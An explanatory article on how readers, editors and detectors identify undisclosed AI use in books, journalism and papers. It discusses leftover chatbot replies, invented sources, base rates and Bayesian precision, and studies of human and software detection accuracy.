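# Audiences as Detectors of Undisclosed AI Involvement

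## Undisclosed AI involvement and how detection is scored

Undisclosed AI involvement is the use of an AI model in making a work or message without telling its audience. The audience is anyone who receives the work and had no part in making it, including readers, fans, forum users, and researchers reading the peer reviews of their own papers. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, audiences have often tried to work out for themselves whether a model was involved in what they were reading or watching.

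In the summer of 2026, Hank Green, a science communicator with a large YouTube following, said "I appreciate the pushback" while answering a pointed question in a video. Pearl (2026) pointed out in *YouTuber Hank Green Is Facing a Fan Revolt Over His AI Use* that chatbots often produce that phrase when a user corrects them, and some viewers suspected that Green was reading a chatbot's text. Green denied it, though he acknowledged using notes from a language model and agreed that the video had an "AI feel". According to Randolph in *Hank Green AI controversy raises questions for science communicators*, he then admitted relying heavily on ChatGPT for research. Although the viewers were wrong about the line by his account, AI did play a larger part in his work than they had known.

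### Degrees of involvement

A writer may take an idea or outline from a chatbot but write every sentence alone, write a draft and have a model correct it, edit a model's draft, or publish a model's output unchanged. In the most extreme case, an operator sets up a social media account with an invented persona and a goal, and a model writes all the posts and replies, which are meant to change people's minds. Readers of such an account are mistaken about who wrote the text and also think they are talking to a person.

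Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, describe AI involvement along four continuous scales: how far the writer could have produced the text without AI, how much effort the writer put in, how deliberately the writer steered the model, and how much of the output went straight into the final text. They gave 727 participants hypothetical situations and found that readers thought disclosure more necessary than writers did. When the writer let the AI take the lead, readers felt a stronger need for disclosure and writers felt a weaker one. This suggests that writers feel least obliged to disclose some of the involvement that readers most want to know about.

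The question "Was AI used?" often has no useful yes-or-no answer. In *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, Xexéo (2026) calls the statement that an author used AI in preparing a manuscript "often true but weak", because it covers anything from a grammar check to the shaping of the argument. A model can also supply a text's central idea without writing any of its sentences.

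Detectors that judge wording and detectors that judge ideas can give opposite answers about the same document. In August 2026 the AI-text detector Pangram, which estimates from a text alone whether a model wrote it, rated a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI", and the editor of the opinion pages defended him on the ground that the argument was his own. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) took up this distinction between wording and ideas with a detector that works from an outline of a document's content and mostly ignores its wording. In tests, Pangram mostly identified whether a person or a model wrote the sentences, and IdeaLens mostly identified which of them supplied the content. When models wrote documents from full human outlines, Pangram flagged 92% as AI and IdeaLens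 7%. When people wrote 50 stories from AI-generated outlines, Pangram flagged 8% and IdeaLens 68%.

In May 2026, readers discovered that quotations and citations in Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* appeared to be invented, and he stated that he had used ChatGPT and Claude "during the research, writing and editing process", according to Northeastern Global News' *Book publishing's AI panic is here* (2026). In October, he wrote in MediaPost's *I'm Out Of Exile* (2026) that he increasingly doubted that asking "Did you use AI to write this?" was very informative. Rosenbaum has an obvious interest in that view, but the research on degrees of involvement supports it.

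### Suspicion, accusation and confirmation

A suspicion is a private belief that someone used AI. It becomes an accusation when the person who holds it states it publicly. Confirmation requires an admission, such as Rosenbaum's, or conclusive independent evidence.

Many cases remain unsettled, including one about an opinion essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert that *The New York Times* published on November 25, 2026. Readers posted screenshots in which Pangram rated over 70 percent of the essay as AI-generated. In *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, Dupré (2026) quotes Alpert as saying that he did not use AI for that essay or his other pieces. The newspaper did not respond to her request for comment. The case also shows that the answer can depend on how a rule defines AI involvement. The *Times* forbids contributors to use generative AI even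 to "clean up" their writing, and Alpert mentioned that he sometimes accepts automatic spelling and grammar suggestions. A strict reader could count those as AI involvement, though they have little to do with what his accusers alleged.

Researchers running an experiment know which items involved AI because they put the test together. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave annotators batches of 60 articles, 30 from established publications and 30 that a model had generated to match their titles, so they could mark every answer right or wrong. Outside experiments, the person best placed to know is usually the accused, who has reasons to deny AI use and may not know everything about how the work was made. Green wrote that "my own process isn't actually clear to me". Northeastern Global News reports that when the publisher Hachette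 pulled a forthcoming horror novel in March 2026, the novel's author denied using AI and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book.

AI detectors can miss machine-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026), a study of Amazon book reviews, cites a finding that leading detectors flag 97% of literary prose from a directly prompted model but only 3% from a model trained further on a particular author's works. When a reader and a detector disagree about a book, the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. An editor with doubts can ask for evidence of how the work was made, such as drafts, layered files, time-lapse recordings or version histories. Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, recommends doing this and comparing the work with a reporter's earlier articles, but concludes that certainty will be impossible in most cases.

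A publication date can occasionally clear a book of suspected AI use, though not a book from 2025. Dibia found reviewers who attributed books from 2018 and 2019 to AI, although both came out years before ChatGPT.

### From cue to consequence

An audience's inference can pass through five steps, and mistakes can enter at each: a cue, an individual judgement, the pooling of several judgements, a check by an institution, and a consequence for the person accused.

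The cue may be a trace, a concrete remnant of AI use such as a leftover prompt or an invented source. More often, as with Green's four words, it is a style cue, a feature of wording, structure or appearance that people associate with AI but that humans also produce.

Whether readers suspect AI depends on their expectations as well as on the text. For *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues collected 11,882 tags that Wikipedia editors had used to mark pages as AI-generated, and surveyed 74 students in Vermont. The students took neutral, unemotional prose as a sign of AI, while the Wikipedia editors, whose house style is neutral, looked for enthusiasm and promotional language. This evidence suggests that readers often suspect AI when writing does not fit its setting, but they can be wrong about its origin even when the misfit is real.

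Pooling judgements can correct individual errors if the judgements are independent and based on evidence. Dibia distinguishes ambient suspicion, meaning isolated charges that cite no concrete evidence and often express dislike of the writing, from corroborated suspicion, in which several people independently make the same charge about an item and cite concrete evidence. Among 863 critical reviews of 78 bestsellers, 38 were scored as alleging AI authorship. Eight books received two or more of these reviews, but reviewers of only four of them also cited evidence, such as AI-generated images or an author who seemed not to exist. A large count can also overstate the number of independent judgements, since three editors placed about 70% of the thousands of Wikipedia tags that Morgenstern and colleagues gathered.

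A publisher, newspaper or journal may then check. *We Got Hosed* (The Martello Journal, 2026) reports that the Irish literary magazine received an anonymous email on November 30, 2026 alleging that one of its contributors had built much of a writing career on AI-generated material. The editors reviewed the analysis, did their own, and became convinced that they had published such material. The contributor denied it. The editors declined to name the person, saying that they were not experts and should not act as judge and jury. Hachette, by contrast, withdrew the novel despite its author's denial.

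### Rates, base rates and precision

Two numbers describe how well a reader does in a test. The true positive rate is the share of AI-made items that the reader flags as AI-made, and the false positive rate is the share of human-made items flagged the same way. An accused author needs to know the precision, which is the share of the works flagged by this reader that really involve AI. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all items in the setting that involve undisclosed AI.

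In a set of 1,000 works with a base rate of 1%, ten involve AI and 990 are human. A reader who catches 80% of the AI works and wrongly flags 10% of the human ones will flag eight of the ten and 99 of the 990, so only eight of the 107 flags are correct.

| Base rate | AI works caught | Human works wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 of 10 | 99 of 990 | about 7% |
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 47% |
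| 50% | 400 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 89% |

The reader's skill is the same in every row. The bottom row corresponds to experiments that use equal numbers of human and AI items, as Russell and colleagues did with their articles, but few real settings have that mix. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram over articles from three national newspapers and found AI use in 0.7% of news stories and 4.5% of opinion pieces. If those figures are the base rates, the reader in the example would have a precision of about 5% on news stories and 27% on opinion pieces. Across some 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025, the detected share was about 9%, which would give the reader a precision of 44%.

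AI text is much more common in some other settings. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, ranging from 11.6% on the most central sites to 27.5% on the least connected. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by the second quarter of 2026, books with substantial AI text accounted for about 20% of self-published genre fiction and books with light AI text for another 19%. The same reader's accusation of AI use could therefore be probably wrong about a news story in a national paper but probably right about a self-published romance.

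These base rates are approximate, partly because they depend on how much AI use counts as involvement. The figure for genre fiction is 20% or 39%, depending on whether light use counts. In the newspaper audit, almost half of the flagged articles were labeled "mixed", and Russell and colleagues say they cannot infer what part AI played in those. The true positive rate also depends on the definition, since a reader who spots fully generated text may miss a human draft that a model has polished. The web estimate also includes pages that disclose their AI use. Disclosure seems too rare in newspapers to affect that estimate much. The newspaper researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that seven disclosed AI use.

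Known error rates do allow a correction for a whole collection. If *b* is the base rate, the share of works that a reader flags equals TPR × *b* + FPR × (1 − *b*), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Solving for *b* gives

*b* = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The reader in the middle row flags 170 works out of 1,000, so *b* = (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.10, which is the correct figure. Visokay and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this correction, with error rates that vary by language, type of site and length of text. The correction gives the number of works that involve AI, but it doesn't identify which 80 of the 170 flags are right. Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of the publication Indicator, drew a similar distinction when he told the Reuters Institute that he considers Pangram probably solid across thousands of texts but is "extremely worried"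 about its use in individual cases.

### Weighing one cue against another

Bayes' rule gives the general method for updating a belief on evidence, and its simplest form uses odds. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a cue appears in AI-made items than in human-made ones. In the example, the reader's flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. This turns odds of 1 to 99 into 8 to 99, the same 7% as in the table.

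Suppose a leftover prompt appears in one in 200 AI-made works and one in 200,000 human-made works. Its likelihood ratio is then 1,000, so finding one raises the odds that a work is AI-made from 1:99 to about 10:1. Five style cues that are each 1.5 times as common in AI text as in human text have a combined ratio of less than 8 if they are independent. The ratio is lower if the cues tend to occur together, because each additional cue then mostly repeats information from the earlier ones.

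### Coverage

Precision concerns only the works an audience flags, while coverage is the share of all undisclosed AI involvement in a real setting that the audience notices and reports. A high true positive rate in a test does not guarantee high coverage, because researchers give the reader each item, ask about AI involvement and record the answer. In ordinary life, somebody has to open the work, read it closely enough to notice something, and then report it. To use invented figures, if careful readers reach half of the AI works in a market, recognise 80% of those, and report one in ten of the works they recognise, coverage is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 4%. A popular work is more likely to be reported, since any one of its many readers can do so.

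Coverage is also harder to measure than precision. Investigators can try to establish which of a sample of accusations were right, but measuring coverage requires estimating how many AI works nobody flagged. Accusations based on a leftover prompt as rare as the one above would be very reliable, but an audience that relied on it alone would miss 199 of every 200 AI works.

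## Prompts, invented sources and other traces left in published work

A chatbot often surrounds the text a writer asked for with remarks to the writer. It may begin with "Certainly!", explain its changes and offer further help. The chat window also has labels, such as the one on the button for requesting another answer or a line showing how long the model took. A writer who copies all of this into a manuscript without rereading it will publish the remarks and labels along with the text.

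Other traces are in the content of the answer. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can invent a plausible book title or quotation. It can also repeat sentences that somebody else published. A writer who doesn't check the answer won't notice either problem.

Readers can recognise such traces without judging anyone's style. A chatbot's offer to improve a passage is out of place in the middle of a love scene, and anyone can search a library catalogue to see whether a recommended book exists. A second reader can also repeat the check and get the same answer, which is much harder when judging whether a paragraph sounds machine-written.

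### Chatbot replies in three romance novels

In May 2025 a member of ReverseHarem, a Reddit forum for romances in which the heroine has several male partners, posted screenshots from *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2* by Lena McDonald. Chapter three contained the sentence "I've rewritten the passage to align more with J. Bree's style", followed by a description of that style. Bree is a bestselling romance and fantasy author. Tangermann, in *Readers Annoyed When Fantasy Novel Accidentally Leaves AI Prompt in Published Version*, reports that another forum member got a copy of the book to confirm the find. The passage no longer appears in the book.

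In January, members of another Reddit forum had seen screenshots of a similar passage from K.C. Crowne's *Dark Obsession*. It began "Thought for 13 seconds" and introduced a new version of a scene, with more humour and a more relatable heroine. A Threads user found the words "This is already quite strong, but it can be tightened" in a printed copy of a novel by Rania Faris. On May 21 the account Indie Book Spotlight gathered screenshots of all three on Bluesky, and the story spread.

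The authors responded differently. Crowne admitted using AI. The Daily Dot's *Authors slammed after AI prompts show up in published books* cites a Facebook comment, apparently from Crowne, that mentioned "very minor edits", and Crowne told the site that the leftover text was an "honest mistake". Crowne told Tangermann that it came from uploading the wrong draft file. In both statements Crowne described using AI occasionally for brainstorming and writer's block, and said that every story was "fundamentally my own".

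Faris blamed a beta reader, someone who comments on a manuscript before publication. The writer Amy Perez said Faris offered to share messages in which the beta reader confessed, but then did not send them. It is still unclear who used the chatbot on Faris's book. Neither Tangermann nor The Daily Dot could find contact details for McDonald, and neither reported an answer from her.

The leftover passages are a chatbot's replies, though much of the coverage called them prompts, and all three refer to text that already existed. They fit equally well with an author who asked for help with their own draft and one who had the chatbot write the draft too. The difference matters because Amazon, Tangermann notes, does not require sellers to disclose "AI-assisted" content, so a leftover reply doesn't by itself establish that an author broke the retailer's rules.

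One reviewer on the book-rating site Goodreads assumed that all of McDonald's writing involved AI because three books in the series had come out within two months. Forum members encouraged one another to leave one-star ratings, and by one member's account the book's average fell from 4.0 to 2.88 within an hour. Those ratings were based on the same few screenshots, so they added no evidence about AI use.

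It is less clear why earlier readers had not mentioned the passages. McDonald's book had been on sale for about two months, if the Goodreads reviewer gave the right release date. The Canadian novelist Krista Ball was amazed that none of Crowne's early readers had said anything, and offered what she called a "paranoid theory" that some people only skim. Tangermann suggests that Crowne's readers may not know about the AI use or may not care. Ball's and Tangermann's explanations are both conjecture. If Crowne did upload the wrong file, the early readers may have had a copy without the passages.

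### Chatbot phrases in journal papers

Such text also survives in scientific papers, even though editors and reviewers read them before publication. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, had reported more than 30 examples by October 2023 on PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Signs of undeclared ChatGPT use in papers mounting* (2023). One of his search terms is "Regenerate response", the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT. In one comment he asked how the words had got past "the coauthors, editors, referees, copy editors, and typesetters".

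Retraction Watch's list *Papers and peer reviews with evidence of ChatGPT writing*, built on his search strategy, has 91 distinct papers, two peer reviews and one author's response to reviewers. The papers include preprints and theses as well as journal articles. Academ-AI, a larger collection by Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, had 768 examples in its most recent analysis. When it held about 500 examples, the button label appeared in 58 of them, about a fifth included advice to consult more recent or authoritative sources, and fewer than one in ten included a statement that the text came from a language model.

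Software can find papers that contain leftover chatbot text, but someone still has to read them, because a paper about chatbots may quote such text on purpose. Cabanac's *Problematic Paper Screener* describes a tool that searches 130 million publications every week for this text and other signs of bogus research. Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals* reports that the news site 404 Media found 115 articles just by searching Google Scholar for "As of my last knowledge update".

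Some of these finds led to confirmation that AI had been used. After Cabanac spotted the button label in a 2023 paper in *Physica Scripta*, the authors admitted that ChatGPT had helped them draft it, Futurism reported, and the journal retracted the paper because they had not declared this. The same label turned up in the reference list of a paper in *PLOS ONE*. The label was harmless there, but it prompted a check of the whole list, which found 18 of the 76 references that appeared not to exist and might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The journal retracted that paper too, although its authors said they had used only Grammarly, a writing assistant.

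Most examples have had no such consequence. Of the first 500 or so in Academ-AI, journals had corrected or retracted 15.

### What a leftover reply is worth as evidence

The earlier example of a leftover prompt had a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A leftover reply has the same ratio if, to use invented figures again, it appears in 1 in 100 books written with AI, and something that looks the same appears in 1 in 100,000 books written without AI, perhaps because a novelist is imitating a chatbot. If a reader starts with a 10% probability that a book involves AI, finding the reply raises the odds from 1:9 to 1,000:9, a probability of about 99%.

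The evidence is this strong only because the trace is so rare in human work. The table varies how often the trace appears in human books, while holding the starting probability at 10% and the rate in AI books at 1%.

| Human books containing the trace | Likelihood ratio | Probability of AI involvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 53% |
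| 1 in 100 | 1 | 10% |

The calculation depends on the passage being in the book. Screenshots are easy to fake, so the forum member helped by getting McDonald's novel and looking for the passage, although The Daily Dot could not independently verify the result.

The 99% is also the probability that a model was involved at all. To learn how much it did, a reader would have to compare how often leftover replies appear in books that a chatbot wrote and in books that a chatbot only edited. If they are equally common in both, the likelihood ratio is 1, and finding a reply doesn't favor either possibility. In that case, the reply can't show whether Crowne wrote the stories, as Crowne claims.

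### Invented books, quotations and references

A false source is weaker evidence of AI than a leftover chatbot reply, since people made citation errors and invented quotations long before chatbots existed. But enough false sources in one work can be hard to explain without AI.

On May 18, 2025, the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which did not exist, according to Gizmodo's *Chicago Paper Publishes ‘Summer Reading List’ of Fake Books Created With AI*. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had run it a few days earlier. The list attributed the fake books to real authors, including Isabel Allende and Min Jin Lee. Futurism (2025) traced the discovery to a book podcaster known as Tina Books, who posted the page on Instagram, and the novelist Rachael King, who shared it on Bluesky. Lee then said that she had not written the novel listed under her name and would not be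 writing it, according to PEN America's *AI generated fake book reflects danger to journalism* (2025).

The page had no byline. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, took responsibility and told 404 Media that he had used AI to generate it (*Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, 2025). He said he normally checked such material but had not this time. Fortune (2025) reported that King Features, which had distributed the section to both newspapers, fired him. Nobody at the owner of the *Sun-Times* had reviewed the section before it went to print, according to a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes from 404 Media's follow-up. Readers were apparently the first to check the list, and it was circulating widely within two days of appearing in Chicago. Many people who read about new books know what Allende has written, so this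 error was unusually easy to catch.

Quotations are harder to check, because a reader has to find the original or ask the person quoted. The New York Times examined sections of Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, and its article *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* describes more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in them. The book quotes the technology journalist Kara Swisher comparing AI language models to a mirror, but she said she "never said that." The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett said two quotations attributed to her book were not in it and were also wrong about her subject.

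Other errors in the book were less clearly AI-generated. One quotation from the scholar Meredith Broussard was genuine, but it came from a radio interview, not the book Rosenbaum cited. The philosopher Lee McIntyre recognised the first half of a quotation as his own but said the second half was not verbatim. A human author working from untidy notes could make either mistake. Rosenbaum removed most of the doubt by acknowledging "a handful of improperly attributed or synthetic quotes", which he called an accident.

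He also said he had disclosed his use of chatbots in the acknowledgments. If so, readers of the book could have known that AI was involved, but not that it had generated some of the quotations.

Accounts differ on who discovered the false quotations. Northeastern Global News credits readers, while The New York Times describes its own examination of the book and does not mention a tip. At least one reader, a Techdirt writer, had earlier noticed many phrases typical of chatbots in an excerpt published by *Wired*, but considered them inconclusive because people use the same phrases, according to *AI Fabricated Quotes In A Book About AI Undermining Truth*. The false quotations, which became public about a week later, were evidence that the newspaper could put to Rosenbaum and to the people he had quoted.

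A researcher named in a false reference may be the first to notice it. In early 2026, Cabanac received an automatic notice that a dentistry paper had cited him, but he did not recognise the reference. Its title resembled that of one of his preprints, but it named *Nature* as the journal and its identifier did not lead to the preprint. After he reported this on PubPeer, the dentistry paper's journal corrected the paper. One of its authors said that the reference was suggested by a language model and did not affect the conclusions.

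Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, show how difficult it is to separate machine errors from human ones. The company Grounded AI used software to check the references in more than 4,000 publications from 2025 and rank the publications by how suspicious they looked. Journalists at *Nature* then examined the top 100 by hand. They found 65 with at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist, and 22 whose suspicious references were genuine. The other 13 were unclear, in some cases because the sources were in regional journals in other languages or because the mistakes looked like ones a person might make.

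False references are hard to spot partly because models often build them from real pieces, such as an actual author and the right journal for the subject. Naddaf and Quill cite an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write six literature reviews with 176 references. Nearly 20% were fabricated. Of those that corresponded to real publications, 45% contained errors, often in the identifier. People make small errors like these too, so an incorrect identifier is poor evidence of AI use by itself. A reference to a paper that never existed is considerably better evidence.

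### A review that overlapped with another

On January 6, 2026, *The New York Times* published Alex Preston's review of *Watching Over Her*, a novel by Jean-Baptiste Andrea. In late March a reader told the newspaper that the review resembled Christobel Kent's, which *The Guardian* had published in August 2025. Graphic Online's *New York Times drops freelance journalist who used AI*, a reprint of *The Guardian*'s report, compares some of the wording. Kent's "lazy Machiavellian Stefano" appears in Preston's review with a comma after "lazy". Both reviews call the novel a love song to "a country of contradictions" and continue with much the same adjectives.

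The reader had found an overlap, which people can also produce by copying. The AI use emerged when the newspaper questioned Preston and he admitted it. According to an editors' note of March 30, reproduced in Schaub's *NYT drops book reviewer who admits to AI use*, an AI tool had incorporated material from Kent's review and Preston failed to remove it. The newspaper stopped working with him. He told TheWrap that he had not used AI for his books or other published pieces (*New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use*, 2026).

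Preston gave the critic Sam Leith a fuller explanation in *Why LLMs Ruin Everything*. He said he had written a draft that was too short and, in a hurry, asked an AI tool to "expand and smooth it" and apply American spelling and the newspaper's house style. Leith believed Preston, whom he describes as a friendly acquaintance. He rejected the idea that AI was a cover story for ordinary plagiarism because, he argued, nobody sane would expect to copy *The Guardian* in *The New York Times* unnoticed. He suggested that the borrowed lines were so recognisable because few reviews of a new novel exist, which left the model little other material to mix them with.

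That is plausible, but the account of how much the tool wrote still comes from Preston. The overlap shows where some of the wording came from, but not who wrote the remaining sentences, whose substance Preston says was "in the vast majority" his own.

In *A New York Times critic used AI to write his review*, Kavanagh (2026) observes that the critic's apology seems to imply that there would have been no issue if he had removed the borrowed language. She disagrees because she thinks the use of AI in criticism is itself the problem. But removing the language would probably have prevented the discovery, since the reader who reported it had reported nothing else and the review had already been online for more than two months.

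### What careful users leave behind

A writer can delete a chatbot's remarks in seconds, but checking every quotation and reference takes much longer, so an author who wants to avoid exposure may remove the obvious leftovers and leave false information in place. As phrases like "Regenerate response" become well known, their disappearance from new papers would be weak evidence that authors had stopped using AI or started checking its output. OpenAI's removal of the button from ChatGPT would also make that particular phrase rarer.

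The absence of a leftover reply is only weak evidence that a book was written without AI. In the invented example above, 99% of AI-written books and nearly all human ones contain no such reply, so finding none lowers the probability of AI involvement from 10% to about 9.9%.

Studies of scientific writing suggest that most AI-assisted papers contain no such traces. Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* describes research by Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University, who estimated AI use statistically in more than a million papers. Most of the papers with suspected AI use did not disclose it, whether or not the journal had a policy on AI. The disclosure rate rose from about 0.1% in 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. Their method could not reliably distinguish polishing from outright generation, so the result includes many minor uses. Even so, the several hundred papers in Academ-AI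 are probably a very small part of all papers with undisclosed AI use.

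## How accurately readers judge prose by its style

When a text contains no leftover chatbot reply and no false source, a suspicious reader has only the writing to judge. Researchers have tested this kind of judgement many times, and accuracy has ranged from chance to nearly perfect, depending largely on who the readers were and what they read.

### Early results close to chance

In six experiments by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), about 4,600 people read self-descriptions written for professional, hospitality and dating sites and judged whether a person or a language model had written each one. Dibia gives their accuracy as 50–52%, where guessing would give 50%. Participants took first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but a model that has learned from human writing uses all of these too. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans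 can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, note that some features of the profiles did predict AI authorship, but that readers also relied on features that did not.

Clark and colleagues (2021) tried to train readers to tell AI text from human text. One group received written advice about cues, another received examples with explanations, and a third compared a labelled human text with a labelled AI text. Only the examples helped significantly, and training raised accuracy to only about 55%. Readers also did worse with GPT-3 than with the older GPT-2, which suggested early on that newer models would be harder to detect.

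Readers in a study by Porter and Machery (2024) correctly judged whether a poem was written by AI or a human about 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty, so a reader who assumes the better poem is the human one will be wrong more than half the time. In an experiment by Köbis and Mossink, participants could tell AI poems from human ones when the AI poems were a random sample, but not when a person had picked the best ones. An author who passes off AI text can also pick the best output.

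### Readers who write with chatbots

Few of the people Jakesch or Clark tested can have read much AI text, because ChatGPT had not yet appeared. Russell and colleagues wanted to know how well people could do at best, so they looked for readers with more experience. They took 150 non-fiction articles of up to about 1,000 words from eight American publications, including *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*. For each one, a model wrote a counterpart from the title, subtitle, publication and approximate length. Annotators read each article without its title, gave a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 5, highlighted telling passages and wrote a paragraph of explanation.

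GPT-4o wrote the 30 AI articles in the first batch. Four annotators who did not use chatbots for writing flagged, on average, 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written, so they could barely tell the two apart. Five annotators who regularly wrote or edited with chatbots flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones. Average confidence was 4.0 in the first group and 4.4 in the second, so confidence would have been a poor guide to which annotators to believe.

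The five strong annotators, whom Russell and colleagues call experts, then judged four more batches of articles. One included articles that GPT-4o had written and then reworded sentence by sentence. For the last batch, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader using the guidebook.

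| Source of the 30 AI articles | Caught by a majority of the five | Caught by individual experts | Human articles that individuals wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 87–97% | 0–7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 80–100% | 0–30% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 30 | 87–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-pro | 29 | 17–100% | 0–10% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid known clues | 30 | 0–100% | 0–23% |

The majority vote misjudged only one of the 300 articles, an AI-generated one that it took for human writing. Individual readers sometimes did much worse, but they rarely made the same mistake.

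Of the AI-text detectors that Russell and colleagues tested, only Pangram did about as well as the human readers. It caught 98% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones. A version built for disguised text caught 99.3% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. GPTZero, another commercial detector, caught 85% of the AI articles overall but only 47% of those that o1-pro had written to avoid known clues. Binoculars, an open-source detector, caught 7% of the o1-pro articles written that way.

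### How far the expert result reaches

Russell and colleagues chose their experts for accuracy. Only one of the first five annotators had done well, so they recruited ten more people who edited AI text, used chatbots often and had worked as editors or writers. Each recruit judged five hard articles, which at most two of the original annotators had classified correctly. Five recruits passed by getting at least four right, and four of those five later scored at least 90% on the whole first batch.

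The experts had to score well on the first batch to take part, so only the other four batches are a fair test. On those, the majority vote caught 119 of 120 AI articles and flagged none of the 120 human ones, while the average expert caught about 86% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 6% of the human ones.

The recruitment also shows that experience with chatbots is not enough to make someone an expert. Six of the ten experienced recruits did not qualify, although the five-article trial was too short and too hard to show that they judged ordinary articles poorly. One of the four weak annotators in the first batch used chatbots every day, but not for writing.

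An individual expert's accusations would still often be wrong where AI text is rare. With a true positive rate of 86% and a false positive rate of 6%, about 12% of the expert's accusations would be correct if 1% of texts were AI-generated, and about 60% if 10% were. The panel's majority vote has a much better record, but on a small sample. A panel that wrongly flags 2% of human articles would still have about a 5% chance of judging 150 of them without a mistake. At that rate, only about a third of its flags would be correct if 1% of texts were AI-generated.

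Every AI article in the study was written entirely by a model, and the researchers treated every published article as entirely human. The study therefore didn't test how well the experts would recognise a human draft polished by a model, or a model's draft rewritten by a person. It also included almost no fiction. In a small pilot with stories from a Reddit writing forum, the weak annotators caught 62.5% of the AI stories, but the human writers gave easy clues by using capitals for shouting and spelling "you" as "u". The annotators were also paid $2 an article to look for AI, and few newspaper readers are looking for it.

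### Which style cues hold up

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24%, quotations in 22% and clarity in 20%. These figures include explanations of wrong verdicts, so they don't measure how accurate each cue was.

The weak annotators often looked at the same features as the experts but drew the wrong conclusions. They treated any unusual or "fancy" word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts knew which words chatbots overuse. They thought correct grammar pointed to a person, although the human articles contained more errors. They also attributed neutral prose to AI, as the Vermont students in the Wikipedia study did, and so flagged a lot of ordinary journalism. A neutral tone is common in both human and AI news articles, so its likelihood ratio there is close to 1.

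| Cue | What readers took it to mean | How well it held up in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "testament" and "crucial" | AI, according to experts | Experts found such words even in paraphrased text, but Claude overuses different ones, and human writers use them too |
| "Not only … but also" and lists of exactly three | AI, according to experts | Experts still found these patterns in o1-pro's articles |
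| Faultless grammar | AI, according to experts; human, according to weak annotators | The experts were right about these articles |
| Neutral tone | AI, according to weak annotators | It led to many false positives |
| Contractions and slang | Human, according to one expert | It failed completely with o1-pro |
| People named Emily or Sarah | AI, according to one expert | One of the names appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, but o1-pro preferred the names of real people |
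| Quotations that all sound alike | AI, according to experts | Paraphrasing did not hide it |

Even good cues sometimes misled the experts. When they wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the writer had used a word like "delve". The table has no likelihood ratios because the study does not report how often most cues appeared in the human articles.

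The experts did more than look for the clues listed in the guidebook. When Russell and colleagues gave the guidebook to GPT-4o and used it as a detector, its best version caught 78% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 11% of the human ones. But it caught only one of the 30 articles that o1-pro had written to avoid the guidebook's clues, while four of the five experts each caught at least 26. The experts noticed, for example, that these articles used titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." far more often than journalists do.

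This makes a published list of AI signs less useful than it looks. A reader can learn from it that "testament" is suspicious, but not necessarily how often human writers use the word or what to look for once a model avoids it.

### Forum threads

A forum comment gives readers much less text to judge than an 800-word article. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 participants pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one imitated by GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 70B. Both discussions in a pair responded to the same post and had the same number of comments. Participants identified the human discussion 61% of the time. They did better when the imitation came from GPT-4o (66%) than from Llama (56%), perhaps because Llama's replies were less polished.

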